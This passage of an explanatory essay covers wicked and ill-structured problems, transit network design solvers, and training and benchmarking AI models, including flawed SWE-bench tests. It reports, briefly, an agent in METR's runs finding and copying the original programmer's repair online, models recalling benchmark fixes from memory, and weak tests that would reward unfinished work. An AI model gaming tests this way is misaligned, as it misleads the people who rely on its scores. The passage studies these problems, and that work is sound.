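The evidence so far concerns people who work alone or for a client, whereas wicked problems involve disagreement between stakeholders. Critics of the term "wicked" have asked whether it refers to anything definite. William Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, calls both "wicked" and "ill-structured" residual categories, meaning that people define well-structured problems first and put everything else in the other group. Dunn thinks such a definition is likely to be ambiguous because it describes a problem mostly by what it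 lacks.

A negative definition can be exact, however. An irrational number, for example, is a number that isn't a ratio of two whole numbers. Negative definitions are less useful when things can meet them for many different reasons. Octopuses and beetles are both invertebrates, but they have little in common except that neither has a backbone. A problem with no stopping rule is also different from a problem with no agreed values, and a planner who hears that both are "wicked" learns little about what to do next. The definition becomes more useful if people specify which features are missing.

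Dunn also suspects that the word owes its popularity to its rhetorical power. To many readers, a wicked problem sounds urgent, unusually important, impossible to solve and perhaps evil, whereas in 1967 the word was supposed to remind professionals of their ethical obligations. He points out that "wicked problem" appeared far more often in books between 1965 and 2008 than "ill-structured problem" or "ill-defined problem". These counts are rough evidence, since "wicked problem" is also an ordinary English phrase. Dunn found it in a book of verse from 1897, where it referred to unanswerable examination questions at Cambridge. But his worry about the word is reasonable, because an official who calls homelessness wicked may be accurately describing a dispute or making an excuse for having done nothing.

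Another objection is that scientific research has many of the ten properties Rittel and Webber use to distinguish planning from science. A doctor investigating a new disease can't list every possible cause, has no rule for when to stop looking, and may discover that the disease is a symptom of something else, such as polluted water. Trials of a treatment can have lasting consequences for the patients. If these properties are enough to make a problem wicked, then many scientific problems are wicked too, and wickedness doesn't distinguish planning from science.

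The objection succeeds against most of the list, but not all of it. Doctors may argue for years about whether dirty water causes the disease, but the answer doesn't depend on what the water company would prefer. Whether the town should close its only well depends partly on what people value, and the decision will affect some of them more than others. Doctors also face such questions, for example when a drug prolongs life by three months but makes those months miserable. So the important difference is between questions about causes and questions about what is worth doing, and scientists and planners face both.

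Other critics would keep the term "wicked" but treat it as a matter of degree. If each of the ten properties could be present or absent independently, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and only one would have all ten. Closing a street for the summer may cause a bitter argument in a town, but the town can reopen it in autumn. A village may want a dam unanimously but can't easily undo it once it is built. Each problem has some of the properties, so calling either simply wicked or simply tame seems arbitrary. Dunn accordingly places wicked and tame problems at opposite ends of a continuum.

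A defender of Rittel and Webber can agree with this and still object to counting properties as if they all mattered equally. Better surveys can make the village's dam safer, but they can't settle whose interests should come first in the town. That disagreement may be mild or severe, so wickedness comes in degrees. But in this respect, wicked problems differ in kind from those of Simon's architect.

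Dunn doesn't separate the two in this way. He uses the British battleship as an example of a problem that was "ill-structured or wicked" until the departments' cooperation made it well structured, although the Board of Admiralty always had the final say.

Dunn does draw a sharp line between methods. He thinks cost-benefit analysis and linear programming suit well-structured problems, while finding the goals and options takes a second type of method, such as brainstorming. Someone who uses the first type on an ill-structured problem is likely to solve the wrong problem. This is sound practical advice, but it is weaker as an argument against Simon, because Dunn counts Newell's weak methods as the second type, and Newell's own example of a weak method was trying every combination of a lock, a problem about as well structured as a problem can be.

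### Facts and values

People can replace the question of whether a problem is wicked with two plainer ones: does anyone know the relevant facts, and do the people involved agree on what they value? The following grid places five problems according to the answers.

| | Agreed values | Disputed values |
|---|---|---|
| **Known facts** | Choosing a boiler for a given heat loss | Choosing the river or the hill route after everyone accepts the forecasts |
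| **Unknown facts** | Stopping complaints about slow lifts; designing the architect's house at the first meeting | Controlling the water in Florida's canals |

The boiler needs only a calculation. The complaints about lifts come from a story by the management theorist Russell Ackoff, which Dunn retells. Tenants in an office building were threatening to leave because they waited so long for the lifts. Engineers proposed more lifts, faster lifts or a computer to control them, but the rents didn't justify the cost of any of these. Then an assistant suggested putting full-length mirrors beside the lifts. Once the mirrors were up, people could look at themselves and each other, and the wait seemed shorter. Everyone had wanted the complaints to stop, but until then nobody had known that boredom was causing them.

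Dunn considers the mirrors the right solution to the right problem, but that depends on what the tenants valued. The lifts ran no faster, so someone who kept arriving late for meetings would still be late, and might not agree that the problem had been solved. In that case, the lift problem belongs partly in the right-hand column.

The two routes are in that column because people who agree on the forecasts can still disagree about how many minutes a home is worth. In Florida, people disagree about the facts as well. Dunn describes residents who dispute how much the sea is rising, object to paying for spillways that would carry water from the canals into holding pools, and argue about how pure the water must be before anyone drinks it. An analyst could make the problem look well structured by writing an equation that relates the water level to the number of spillways and the level in the pools,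 but the equation would leave out all these disputes.

Research can move a problem up the grid, and negotiation can sometimes move it left. The two axes aren't completely independent, since a resident who doesn't want to pay for a spillway has a reason to doubt that the sea is rising. Each is also a matter of degree. Hydrologists may know the sea level to within a few centimetres, and nine residents in ten may agree about the tax.

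The house is the hardest of the five to place. It belongs with the lifts if the client's wishes are facts that the architect hasn't discovered yet. *Concepts, Structures, and Goals* (Lynch, Ashley and colleagues, 2009) gives a definition that suits the house better. It calls a problem ill-defined when important concepts or criteria are so vague, open or unmanageable that the solver has to "recharacterize" them. A client who asks for a welcoming hall sets such a problem. If the client decides that "welcoming" means a bench by the door only after seeing one in a drawing, the architect couldn't have discovered that wish by asking more questions at the first meeting.

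## Worked example: designing a city's transit network

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that people have built an AGI system and want it to design mass transit for a new city. The builders first run it in a sandbox on data about a made-up city, then on stranger made-up cities to see whether it still works. Its designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant use the example to explain why people would want an independent audit, but they don't specify the system's task. Transport researchers have worked on a formal version of that task for more than forty years.

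### The standard problem and its cost formula

*Learning Heuristics for Transit Network Design and Improvement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Holliday, El-Geneidy and Dudek, 2024) uses a version of the *transit network design problem* with a simplified city. The city consists of a set of possible stops, the streets between them with a driving time for each, and a *demand table*, which gives the number of trips people make between every pair of stops. A solution is a set of bus routes that obeys four rules. Passengers must be able to travel between any two stops with demand between them. There must be exactly as many routes as the user asks for. Each route must have a permitted number of stops and can't visit the same stop twice.

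A program then calculates a cost for the network:

cost = *a* × (mean trip time ÷ *P*) + (1 − *a*) × (total route time ÷ *R*)

The mean trip time includes five minutes for every change of bus, but no waiting at the first stop, because the problem has no timetable. Total route time is how long it takes to drive every route from end to end, which is a rough guide to how many buses and drivers the operator needs. *P* and *R* are constants that bring the two times to a similar scale. The weight *a* ranges from 0, where only the operator's cost counts, to 1, where only the passengers' time counts. The full formula adds a penalty for breaking the rules.

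Holliday and colleagues estimate that a small test city with 30 stops and 12 routes has about 4 × 10¹²⁷ possible networks. As with the delivery company's 200 towns, a computer can therefore compare any two networks but can't check that a particular network is the best of them all.

### A solver trained on invented cities

Andrew Holliday and Gregory Dudek, computer scientists at McGill University, combined two kinds of search in *A Neural-Evolutionary Algorithm for Autonomous Transit Network Design* (2024). Their later paper with El-Geneidy improves the method. They train a neural net to build routes piece by piece in randomly generated 20-stop cities, with a random demand of 60 to 800 trips between each pair of stops. Each time the net extends a route, it receives a reward equal to the drop in cost.

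The trained neural net then becomes part of an *evolutionary algorithm*, which keeps ten transit networks and repeatedly alters them. Each alteration either replaces a route with one generated by the neural net, or adds or removes a stop at the end of a route. The algorithm keeps an alteration if it lowers the cost, and occasionally replaces weaker networks with copies of better ones. Even a short run tries 40,000 networks.

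Holliday and colleagues tested the solver on a standard set of synthetic cities. The largest, Mumford3, has 127 stops and 60 routes. The solver's results there depended heavily on the weight:

| Weight | Mean trip | Total route time | Trips with three or more transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 (passengers only) | 28.0 minutes | 6,127 minutes | 0% |
| *a* = 0 (operator only) | 61.3 minutes | 1,663 minutes | 43.6% |

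The operator's result improved on the previous record by 4.8 per cent, and the passengers' result by 0.3 per cent. Older methods still did better on the smallest cities. When only passengers counted, a version that joined paths at random had a mean trip of 27.6 minutes and beat the trained neural net, so training helped mainly when the operator's cost mattered. *One Rule to Bring Them All* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on the same benchmarks, where networks designed for passengers often cost the operator two to three times as much as networks designed to save money.

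Holliday and colleagues also redesigned the bus network of Laval, a suburb of Montreal with about 430,000 residents. They treated its 632 census areas as stops and kept the number of routes at 43. With *a* at 0.5, the new networks reduced the mean trip from 123.5 minutes to 86.1 and the total route time from 23,954 minutes to 19,494. Since both numbers fell, the new networks would score better than the old one however the two are weighted.

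The Laval result is good evidence that the solver can handle a large formal problem, but weaker evidence that the city's passengers would save a third of their time. A mean bus trip of two hours is hard to believe in a city of that size, and the cost estimate in the same paper implies about 1,600 buses for 43 routes. The solver also probably had an advantage, because it designed its routes for the simplified map, while Holliday and colleagues had to transfer the existing routes to it.

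Poudel, Swaminathan and Li (2026), in *AlphaTransit*, test a newer solver more realistically, by running each finished network through a traffic simulation. The solver combines a neural net with the kind of lookahead that game-playing programs use. On a model of Bloomington's streets, with buses carrying 30 per cent of travel, 54.6 per cent of potential passengers boarded a bus on the solver's network, compared with 42.8 per cent on the city's existing routes. But Poudel and colleagues point out that the transit agency had broader aims, such as equity and staying within its budget, which their score doesn't explicitly include.

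### Two networks and one weight

Suppose a city has narrowed its choice to two networks, with these invented figures:

| | Mean trip | Total route time |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 20 minutes | 900 minutes |
| Network B | 24 minutes | 600 minutes |

Neither is better on both measures. If the planners use B's values as the constants *P* and *R*, B's cost is *a* + (1 − *a*) = 1 at any weight. A's cost is *a* × 20/24 + (1 − *a*) × 900/600, which is about 1.5 − 0.667*a*. The two costs are equal when *a* is 0.75. The solver picks B at a weight of 0.5, where A's cost is 1.17, and picks A at a weight of 0.9, where A's cost is 0.90.

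As with the freeway's homes and commuter-hours, more computing power wouldn't help the solver choose the weight, because it already knows both times exactly.

The weight also means nothing without the constants. If the planners use A's values instead, A's weighted sum is 1 and B's is *a* × 24/20 + (1 − *a*) × 600/900, or about 0.667 + 0.533*a*. They would then choose B if *a* is below 0.625 and A if it is above. A council that votes for a weight of 0.7 would get B with the first pair of constants and A with the second, even though the buses and passengers are the same. Asking the public to vote on *a* would therefore be a poor way to find out what they want.

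The choice is easier to discuss in terms of money. Suppose the route times count both directions and a bus leaves every 15 minutes. A then needs 900/15 = 60 buses and B needs 40. If a bus costs $200 an hour to run, A costs an extra $4,000 an hour. If passengers make 6,000 trips an hour, A saves them 24,000 minutes, or 400 hours. A is worth the extra money if an hour of a passenger's time is worth more than $10. *Design of Transit Networks* (2026) uses passengers' average value of time to combine operating costs with travel time, and counts a minute of walking as worse than a minute of riding.

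Analysts can estimate the value of time from wages or from what travellers pay to save time. But a pensioner who takes a slow bus to save a dollar may do so because she has little money, and the council has to decide whether her low income justifies building her a slower network.

### Judgments before the calculation

The weight is only one of the things people decide before a solver starts. The Laval study required at least four kinds of judgment:

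| Judgment | Decision for Laval | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The weight | Try *a* at 0, 0.5 and 1 | The solver produces very different networks |
| The boundary | End transit trips to Montreal at a metro station or at the last bus stop in Laval | The rest of the journey doesn't count |
| Whose trips count | Leave out car trips to Montreal, and trips that the existing buses don't connect | The solver has no reason to serve them |
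| The permitted options | Require exactly 43 routes, which run the same way in both directions, and leave the metro where it is | The solver can't propose fewer routes or a one-way loop |

Holliday and colleagues give sensible reasons for these decisions. For example, they left out trips that the existing buses don't connect to compare the old and new networks fairly, and they suggest that people in unserved areas may be car owners who wouldn't take a bus anyway. But a city that used the same table to plan new services would be making a mistake. A district that has never had a bus would have zero demand in the table, so the solver would give it no bus, however many of its residents wanted one.

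The choice of measure can also leave people out. Poudel and colleagues report the percentage of passengers who board, counting only the demand that the network can reach. Their selected design for Bloomington covers 117 of the 143 points on the map. People who live at the other 26 can't reach a bus, so they aren't counted in that percentage. The training score includes a separate term for coverage, but Poudel and colleagues chose its weight and six others by hand. They say planners with different goals can set different weights.

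### Judgments after the calculation

A solver may follow the formula correctly and still produce something that nobody wants. Holliday (2025) examined maps of the solver's networks in *Applications of deep reinforcement learning to urban transit network design*, a doctoral thesis with a closely related set of Laval runs. In one network for *a* = 0, twelve routes had only two stops each, all on the same short stretch of road. The solver had apparently connected the city with 31 routes but was required to have 43, so it added the shortest routes it could. Most of the other operator-only networks had similar clusters, and so did one network for *a* = 0.5.

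This mistake is easy to fix. Holliday suggests deleting the extra routes and taking them as a sign that 43 was too many. But the formula gave these networks a good score, so somebody had to look at the map and know that a bus shuttling between two neighbouring stops, in parallel with eleven others, is absurd.

In the existing network, 38 routes visit Cartier, the metro station closest to Montreal. In the solver's networks for *a* = 0.5, the average was about one. Holliday thinks this may show that a network with a few big terminals is less efficient than one that spreads its connections out. But Laval's planners may have had good reasons for those 38 routes that the formula leaves out, such as making it easy to get home when the metro stops running. The solver's networks would have a lower cost under either explanation, so the cost alone can't show which is right.

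An average can also hide a district that gets worse service. Suppose that in network A, nine trips in ten take 18 minutes, while the tenth, from a district on a hill, takes 38. The mean is still 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 38 = 20 minutes. If the trip from the hill used to take 25 minutes, residents there will object, which no one could have predicted from the formula.

The planners could add a rule that no district's mean may exceed the city's by more than ten minutes. Network A would then fail, since the hill is 18 minutes above the mean. *AGORA* (Cho and Wu, 2026) tests limits of this kind and a limit on the share of trips that go unserved. Almost every plan passed on a test network with 15 stops, but most failed on one with 30, so planners can't simply copy the limits from one city to another. They also have to choose the groups. If they combined the hill with a well-served district beside it, the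 gap could disappear from the figures while the hill residents travelled just as slowly.

Some objections won't come up until people see a map with their own street on it. A resident might point out that the new stop is at the bottom of a slope that is icy all winter, so the older people at the top can't get to it. The demand table doesn't include ice. The planners can add a rule about slopes and rerun the solver, but they also have to decide whether this objection justifies a longer route for everyone else.

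Planners usually collect such objections at public hearings, where some groups are heard more than others. Cho and Wu describe online hearings that Boston's transit authority held in July 2022 about a new bus network. Elected officials spoke first, then residents had a few minutes each, and most of them asked to keep their own route. Researchers have found that older, richer people and car owners are overrepresented at local meetings, so the passengers who depend most on the bus may be the least likely to speak.

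Passengers also judge a transit system on more than its routes. *Demand responsive urban public transport system design* (Fernández, De Cea and Malbrán, 2008) describes using network-design optimization in a study for Santiago's new transit system. The system opened in February 2007 before several key parts were ready, and it quickly lost the support of many passengers. The optimization may have been sound, but good routes weren't enough to make the system work.

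### What the demand table reveals about people

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge in *Thoughts on Human Models* that it is hard to specify the task without modelling people at all, because a transit system is for people to use. The demand table, for example, records human behaviour, even though the solver processes it as a grid of numbers. Laval's table came from a survey in which residents reported their recent trips, and each reported trip stood for an estimated number of similar trips.

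The cost formula assumes that passengers take the fastest available route and that a transfer bothers them as much as five extra minutes on the bus. Holliday and colleagues call the five minutes a reasonable estimate of passengers' preferences. By a strict definition, then, the solver contains a model of humans, though a very crude one.

That model is unlikely to do much harm to an audit. The neural net learned from random trips in random cities, so nothing in its training could teach it which designs planners find convincing. It would do the same calculation if the table recorded parcels moving between warehouses. A general system that knew a lot about cities might infer much more from the same table, such as which districts are poor or where people work at night. The danger depends on both the table and what else the system knows.

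Planners also need to know how people would respond to a new network, which the table doesn't show. If buses become faster, some drivers will leave their cars at home, and a few families may move. The Laval and Bloomington studies both keep demand fixed, and Poudel and colleagues list modelling the choice between bus and car as future work. Predicting that choice requires a better model of travellers, so a more accurate design tool would rely more on a model of humans.

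The problem is worse in Kumar and Garrabrant's example, because a new city has no residents to survey. Someone has to forecast where people will live, work and shop, probably from how people behave in other cities. Kumar and Garrabrant require that no system with a human model prepare the task. Read literally, this rules out even ordinary travel-forecasting software, although that software is much too narrow to raise most of their concerns. As a practical compromise, planners could use the forecasting software separately and give the powerful system only the finished table.

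### Dividing the work

With that table, a system without a richer model of people could search far more networks than any planning office, check each one against the rules, and discard any that is worse than another for both passengers and operator. It could also run the search at many values of *a* and report the values at which the chosen network changes, so that the council would compare a few networks instead of arguing about the value of *a*. When somebody raises a new objection and the planners turn it into a rule, the system could redesign the whole network in hours.

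People would have to supply the forecast, choose the criteria, inspect the maps, hear the objections and decide between the remaining networks. Cho and Wu say this last choice is a value judgment that optimization alone can't make. This work takes much longer than the calculation, so a city may be tempted to give some of it to a language model.

Cho and Wu's experiment shows what this might look like. They invented 64 residents with different incomes, ages and ways of travelling, and sampled eight at a time for simulated meetings. Some meetings were mostly affluent older people, and others mostly people who depend on the bus. A language model wrote each resident's criticisms and votes, and a planning program revised the network in response. On the 15-stop network, these discussions roughly halved the operator's cost and made trips somewhat longer. The mix of people in the meeting made no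 statistically significant difference to the average results.

Cho and Wu conclude that how a meeting works may matter more than who attends. The result could also mean that eight characters written by the same language model are more alike than eight real residents. They present the simulation as a way to study planning procedures, not as a realistic public meeting, and they don't propose replacing hearings with it. A city that did so would be relying on models of humans for the judgments that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep independent.

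## How AI systems perform with and without a goal test

A city that let a language model stand in for its residents would be trusting it with a task with no definite test. Language models do very well on many tasks that do have such a test, partly because developers can train them on those tasks without paying anyone to mark the answers. Developers use a *verifiable reward*, a training signal that a program computes without any judgment of the individual answer. The program might be a proof checker or a set of tests for computer code.

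### How a program's score trains a model

Before this training starts, a language model has learned to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then give it problems. The model writes an answer, a program scores the answer, and the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine which words it is likely to write.

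Suppose a model attempts the same problem eight times, and the program gives two of the answers a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0. The average score is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the two right answers and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the other six. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution or point out where it went wrong.

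This is generate and test, except that each round of testing also improves the generator. But if all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a right answer in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight. Learning therefore depends heavily on the quality of the model's first guesses, which come from what it learned from human writing.

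In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
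5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

McCarthy's well-defined problems needed only a test that confirms a correct solution in finite time. Training also needs the test to be fast, because it runs the test so often. If a test took a day, checking 100,000 attempts one after another would take about 274 years. The fifth condition concerns the difficulty in factoring 8,051, where a near miss scored no better than a wild guess. Wei points out that developers can partly get around this by averaging over many problems. A model that solves 34 out of 100 problems is better than one that solves 30, even if each problem is marked only pass or fail.

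One of Wei's examples meets all five conditions. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can check that the eleven don't overlap or stick out, and rank arrangements by the size of the outer hexagon. Google's system AlphaEvolve works on problems like this by what Wei calls a very clever form of guess-and-check. People only want one good arrangement, so it doesn't matter if AlphaEvolve's methods fail on other problems.

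Other tasks take much longer to check than to propose. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to recommend and years to test. The freeway problem fails the first condition, which a faster test wouldn't fix.

People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing, for example, an answer key or a set of tests. This fits Simon's claim that well-structured problems are ones that somebody has formalized.

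Wei's main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says it would be difficult for a hard-to-verify benchmark to become popular, so his evidence includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. He also doesn't measure whether the relation is proportional. The law is more convincing as an explanation of why developers choose the tasks they do.

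Mathematics has many problems that are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of very hard problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The problems are original and unpublished, so a model can't repeat a solution from its training data. A program can check each final answer.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2026 work on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, as an example of the complex skills that language models have mastered. It also cites research in which models failed at multiplication, where an answer is easy to check. An easy check therefore doesn't guarantee success, although the multiplication research dates from 2023 and newer models may do better.

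### Tests that reject good repairs and pass bad ones

In programming, a solution can more easily pass the test without completing the task. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a reported fault that a programmer has already repaired. The model receives the report and the old code, and has to write its own repair. A program then runs two sets of tests, which the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after the repair. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the repair, to check that nothing else has broken.

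Some of these tests rejected correct repairs, so in 2024 OpenAI had 1,699 of the problems each reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then widely used the new version to compare their models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flaws had survived the review. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and another team checked whatever they flagged. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent).

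In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct repair doesn't need. One report was a request to show more information about variables in the diagrams that a tool draws of code. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the report, so a model could write a correct repair and fail because it gave the function a different name.

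In another 26 problems, the tests checked for fixes that the description didn't mention. For example, one programmer had repaired three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so a model that fixes only that fault will fail. The other seven problems had assorted flaws.

The 59.4 per cent figure covers only the problems OpenAI checked, and it can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems that a good model kept failing. Even if the other 362 problems were perfect, the 82 flawed ones would be about 16 per cent of the 500.

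A model may also pass the tests by recalling a solution from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that might have added this setting, so its training data probably included information about the finished repair. OpenAI found that models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of some repairs from memory.

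OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better, which would give OpenAI a strategic reason to abandon it. But OpenAI published examples that other programmers can inspect, and Epoch AI now also calls the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, classed 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of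 the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, only 70 per cent are sound, so a model that passes 80.3 per cent must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the tests check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. In other cases, a model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the description left out.

Tests like these would cause more trouble as a training signal than in a benchmark. Narrow tests make a benchmark underestimate a model, but training on them would teach the model to guess what the original programmer happened to write. Training on tests that check too little would reward the model for unfinished work.

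### Working code that maintainers turn down

Even an accurate test may cover only part of what people want. Wei says any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but can't easily tell whether the site stores passwords safely or whether the next programmer can understand the code.

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has compared tests with human reviews of the same code. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests in 38 per cent of its runs. When METR's staff reviewed 15 of its repairs, they judged that none was ready to use.

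Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests for their new code, which these projects require, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one. This estimate is rough and comes from a very small sample, but it suggests that the agent had done much of the work and left out parts that the tests didn't measure.

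In several other runs, the agent found the original programmer's repair online. METR excluded those runs from its results. The projects' tests couldn't have detected the copying, because a copied repair works as well as the original.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger comparison. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

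METR measured that inconsistency by also giving the maintainers 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, of which the maintainers approved only 68 per cent. METR then expressed each model's approval rate as a share of this figure, so a model with a 34 per cent approval rate would score 50 per cent. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than those from automatic tests.

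The maintainers rejected some repairs because they didn't fix the fault or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. They rejected others that worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer can recognize these problems, but the projects evidently have no complete rule for them, since the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human repairs. People's criteria can change as they grade, and different maintainers may want different things.

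METR doesn't conclude that AI models are unable to satisfy maintainers. The models had one attempt at each repair, while a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores from one model to the next, but it considers this evidence weak because the result depends on which models are compared.

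### Rewards for tasks that a program can't mark

Developers also train models to write letters, give advice and explain things clearly. No program can check a letter the way it can check a proof, so developers mostly score this work using people's preferences, written lists of criteria, or other language models.

For a *preference model*, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a model to give every answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts people's choices. The usual formula is:

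probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 per cent. After this training, the preference model can score new answers without further human judgments, and those scores train the language model much as a checker's scores would. The preference model is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, and it predicts approval.

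A single score can also hide a disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a blunt answer and 40 per cent prefer a gentle one. The preference model learns to score the blunt answer about 0.4 higher, and training pushes the language model towards bluntness with everyone. The score doesn't record how strongly the 60 per cent preferred bluntness, or whether the 40 per cent had a good reason to prefer gentleness. In a decision about a freeway, commuters could outvote the families living beside it in the same way.

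A *rubric* is a written list of criteria with points for each. If a parent asks what to do about a baby with a fever, the rubric might give five points for explaining when to get urgent help, three for asking how old the baby is, and two for using plain words. An answer that does the first and last gets seven out of ten. People can read a rubric and object to it, which is harder with a preference model, but a rubric omits whatever its author didn't think of.

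A program usually can't decide whether an answer uses plain words, so developers often use another language model, called a *model judge*, to apply a rubric. A model judge can also compare an answer with a good example or choose the better of two answers.

| Source of the score | What it measures | Where human judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or code tests | Whether the answer passes | People state the problem and write the checker or tests |
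| Preference model | Which answers people would probably choose | People choose between pairs of answers, following the developers' instructions |
| Rubric | How many listed criteria the answer meets | Somebody selects the criteria and their points, or approves a list that a model drafted |
| Model judge | Whether a language model approves of the answer | People write the judge's instructions, and the judge learned from human text and usually from human ratings |

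METR asked in 2025 how well model judges could replace verifiable rewards on messier tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro offers some evidence, because AI agents and engineers reviewed the same tasks. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers' found 249. When the agents identified a type of flaw, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74 per cent of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks and the agents' review in 4.1 per cent.

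That is fairly good agreement on a technical question, especially as the agents could run the code. But a judge that overlooks weak tests will also approve work that only looks complete, and training would then encourage more of it. The comparison may also overstate how well the agents did, because a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision.

### Scores on ill-structured problems

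Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on tasks that are easy to verify. Li and colleagues gave 16 language models 10,597 written problems, sorted by type, to examine how the models reason on problems with different amounts of structure. The well-structured problems included calculations and word problems, and the intermediate ones included diagnosing a fault. The ill-structured ones were design tasks, case analyses and dilemmas.

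The models averaged 62.4 per cent on well-structured problems, 51.7 per cent on intermediate ones and 57.5 per cent on ill-structured ones. They did worse without a definite test, but their scores didn't fall steadily as the problems became less structured.

The last figure needs care, though, because a problem without a goal test has no answer key. Li and colleagues had one language model, GPT-4.1, mark all the answers against a reference. The reference was the known answer where there was one, and otherwise an answer written by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 57.5 per cent is therefore how often GPT-4.1 accepted an answer after comparing it with Claude's, and a person who actually faced the dilemma might have rejected both answers.

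Li and colleagues collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems, ten from each part of the range, and had 15 of the models solve the same problems. The models often checked their steps and assessed their progress on the well-structured problems but did so much less on the ill-structured ones, while people monitored their work about equally often on both. As the problems became less structured, people also talked more about their goals and the limits of their own knowledge, while the models wrote less about both.

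Li and colleagues think this is consistent with training on verifiable rewards, which gives a model practice at checking answers it can recompute. That is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained with and without such rewards. The models may also be imitating human writing, since people who publish an opinion on a dilemma rarely include all the doubts they had while forming it. GPT-4.1 did the labelling here too, so the results depend on how well it recognizes checking in speech and in text.

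In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave the models written guidance based on the reasoning that had worked best for each type of problem. For a dilemma, the guidance was to identify the values in conflict, list ways to resolve the conflict, and work out where each would lead. The five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems. They gained 18.8 points on dilemmas and 8.4 on case analysis, but only 2.0 on design, with a standard error of 2.6, so the guidance may not have helped with design. The five weakest models lost 3.6 points on average across all problem types.

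The gain on dilemmas may come partly from how the answers were marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the guidance as well as the reference answers for problems with no known solution. A model that followed the guidance might well write an answer more like Claude's, and GPT-4.1 might then judge it better because of that similarity. Having people compare the answers without knowing which were written with the guidance would show how much of the gain was real.

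Many real tasks combine parts that have a goal test with parts that don't. For example, an AI agent may have to design an experiment, run it and write a paper about it.

The engineering has many small goal tests, because a program either runs or crashes. Other researchers judge whether the experiment answers an interesting question and whether its evidence is convincing. The agent could therefore pass every engineering test and still write a paper that they reject.

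### Do people supply all the structure?

Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that AI has succeeded only on well-structured problems, and that people do most of the structuring. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". He lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the design of the network, the choice of problems and the wording of the request. The only contribution he lists for the machine is adjusting parameters.

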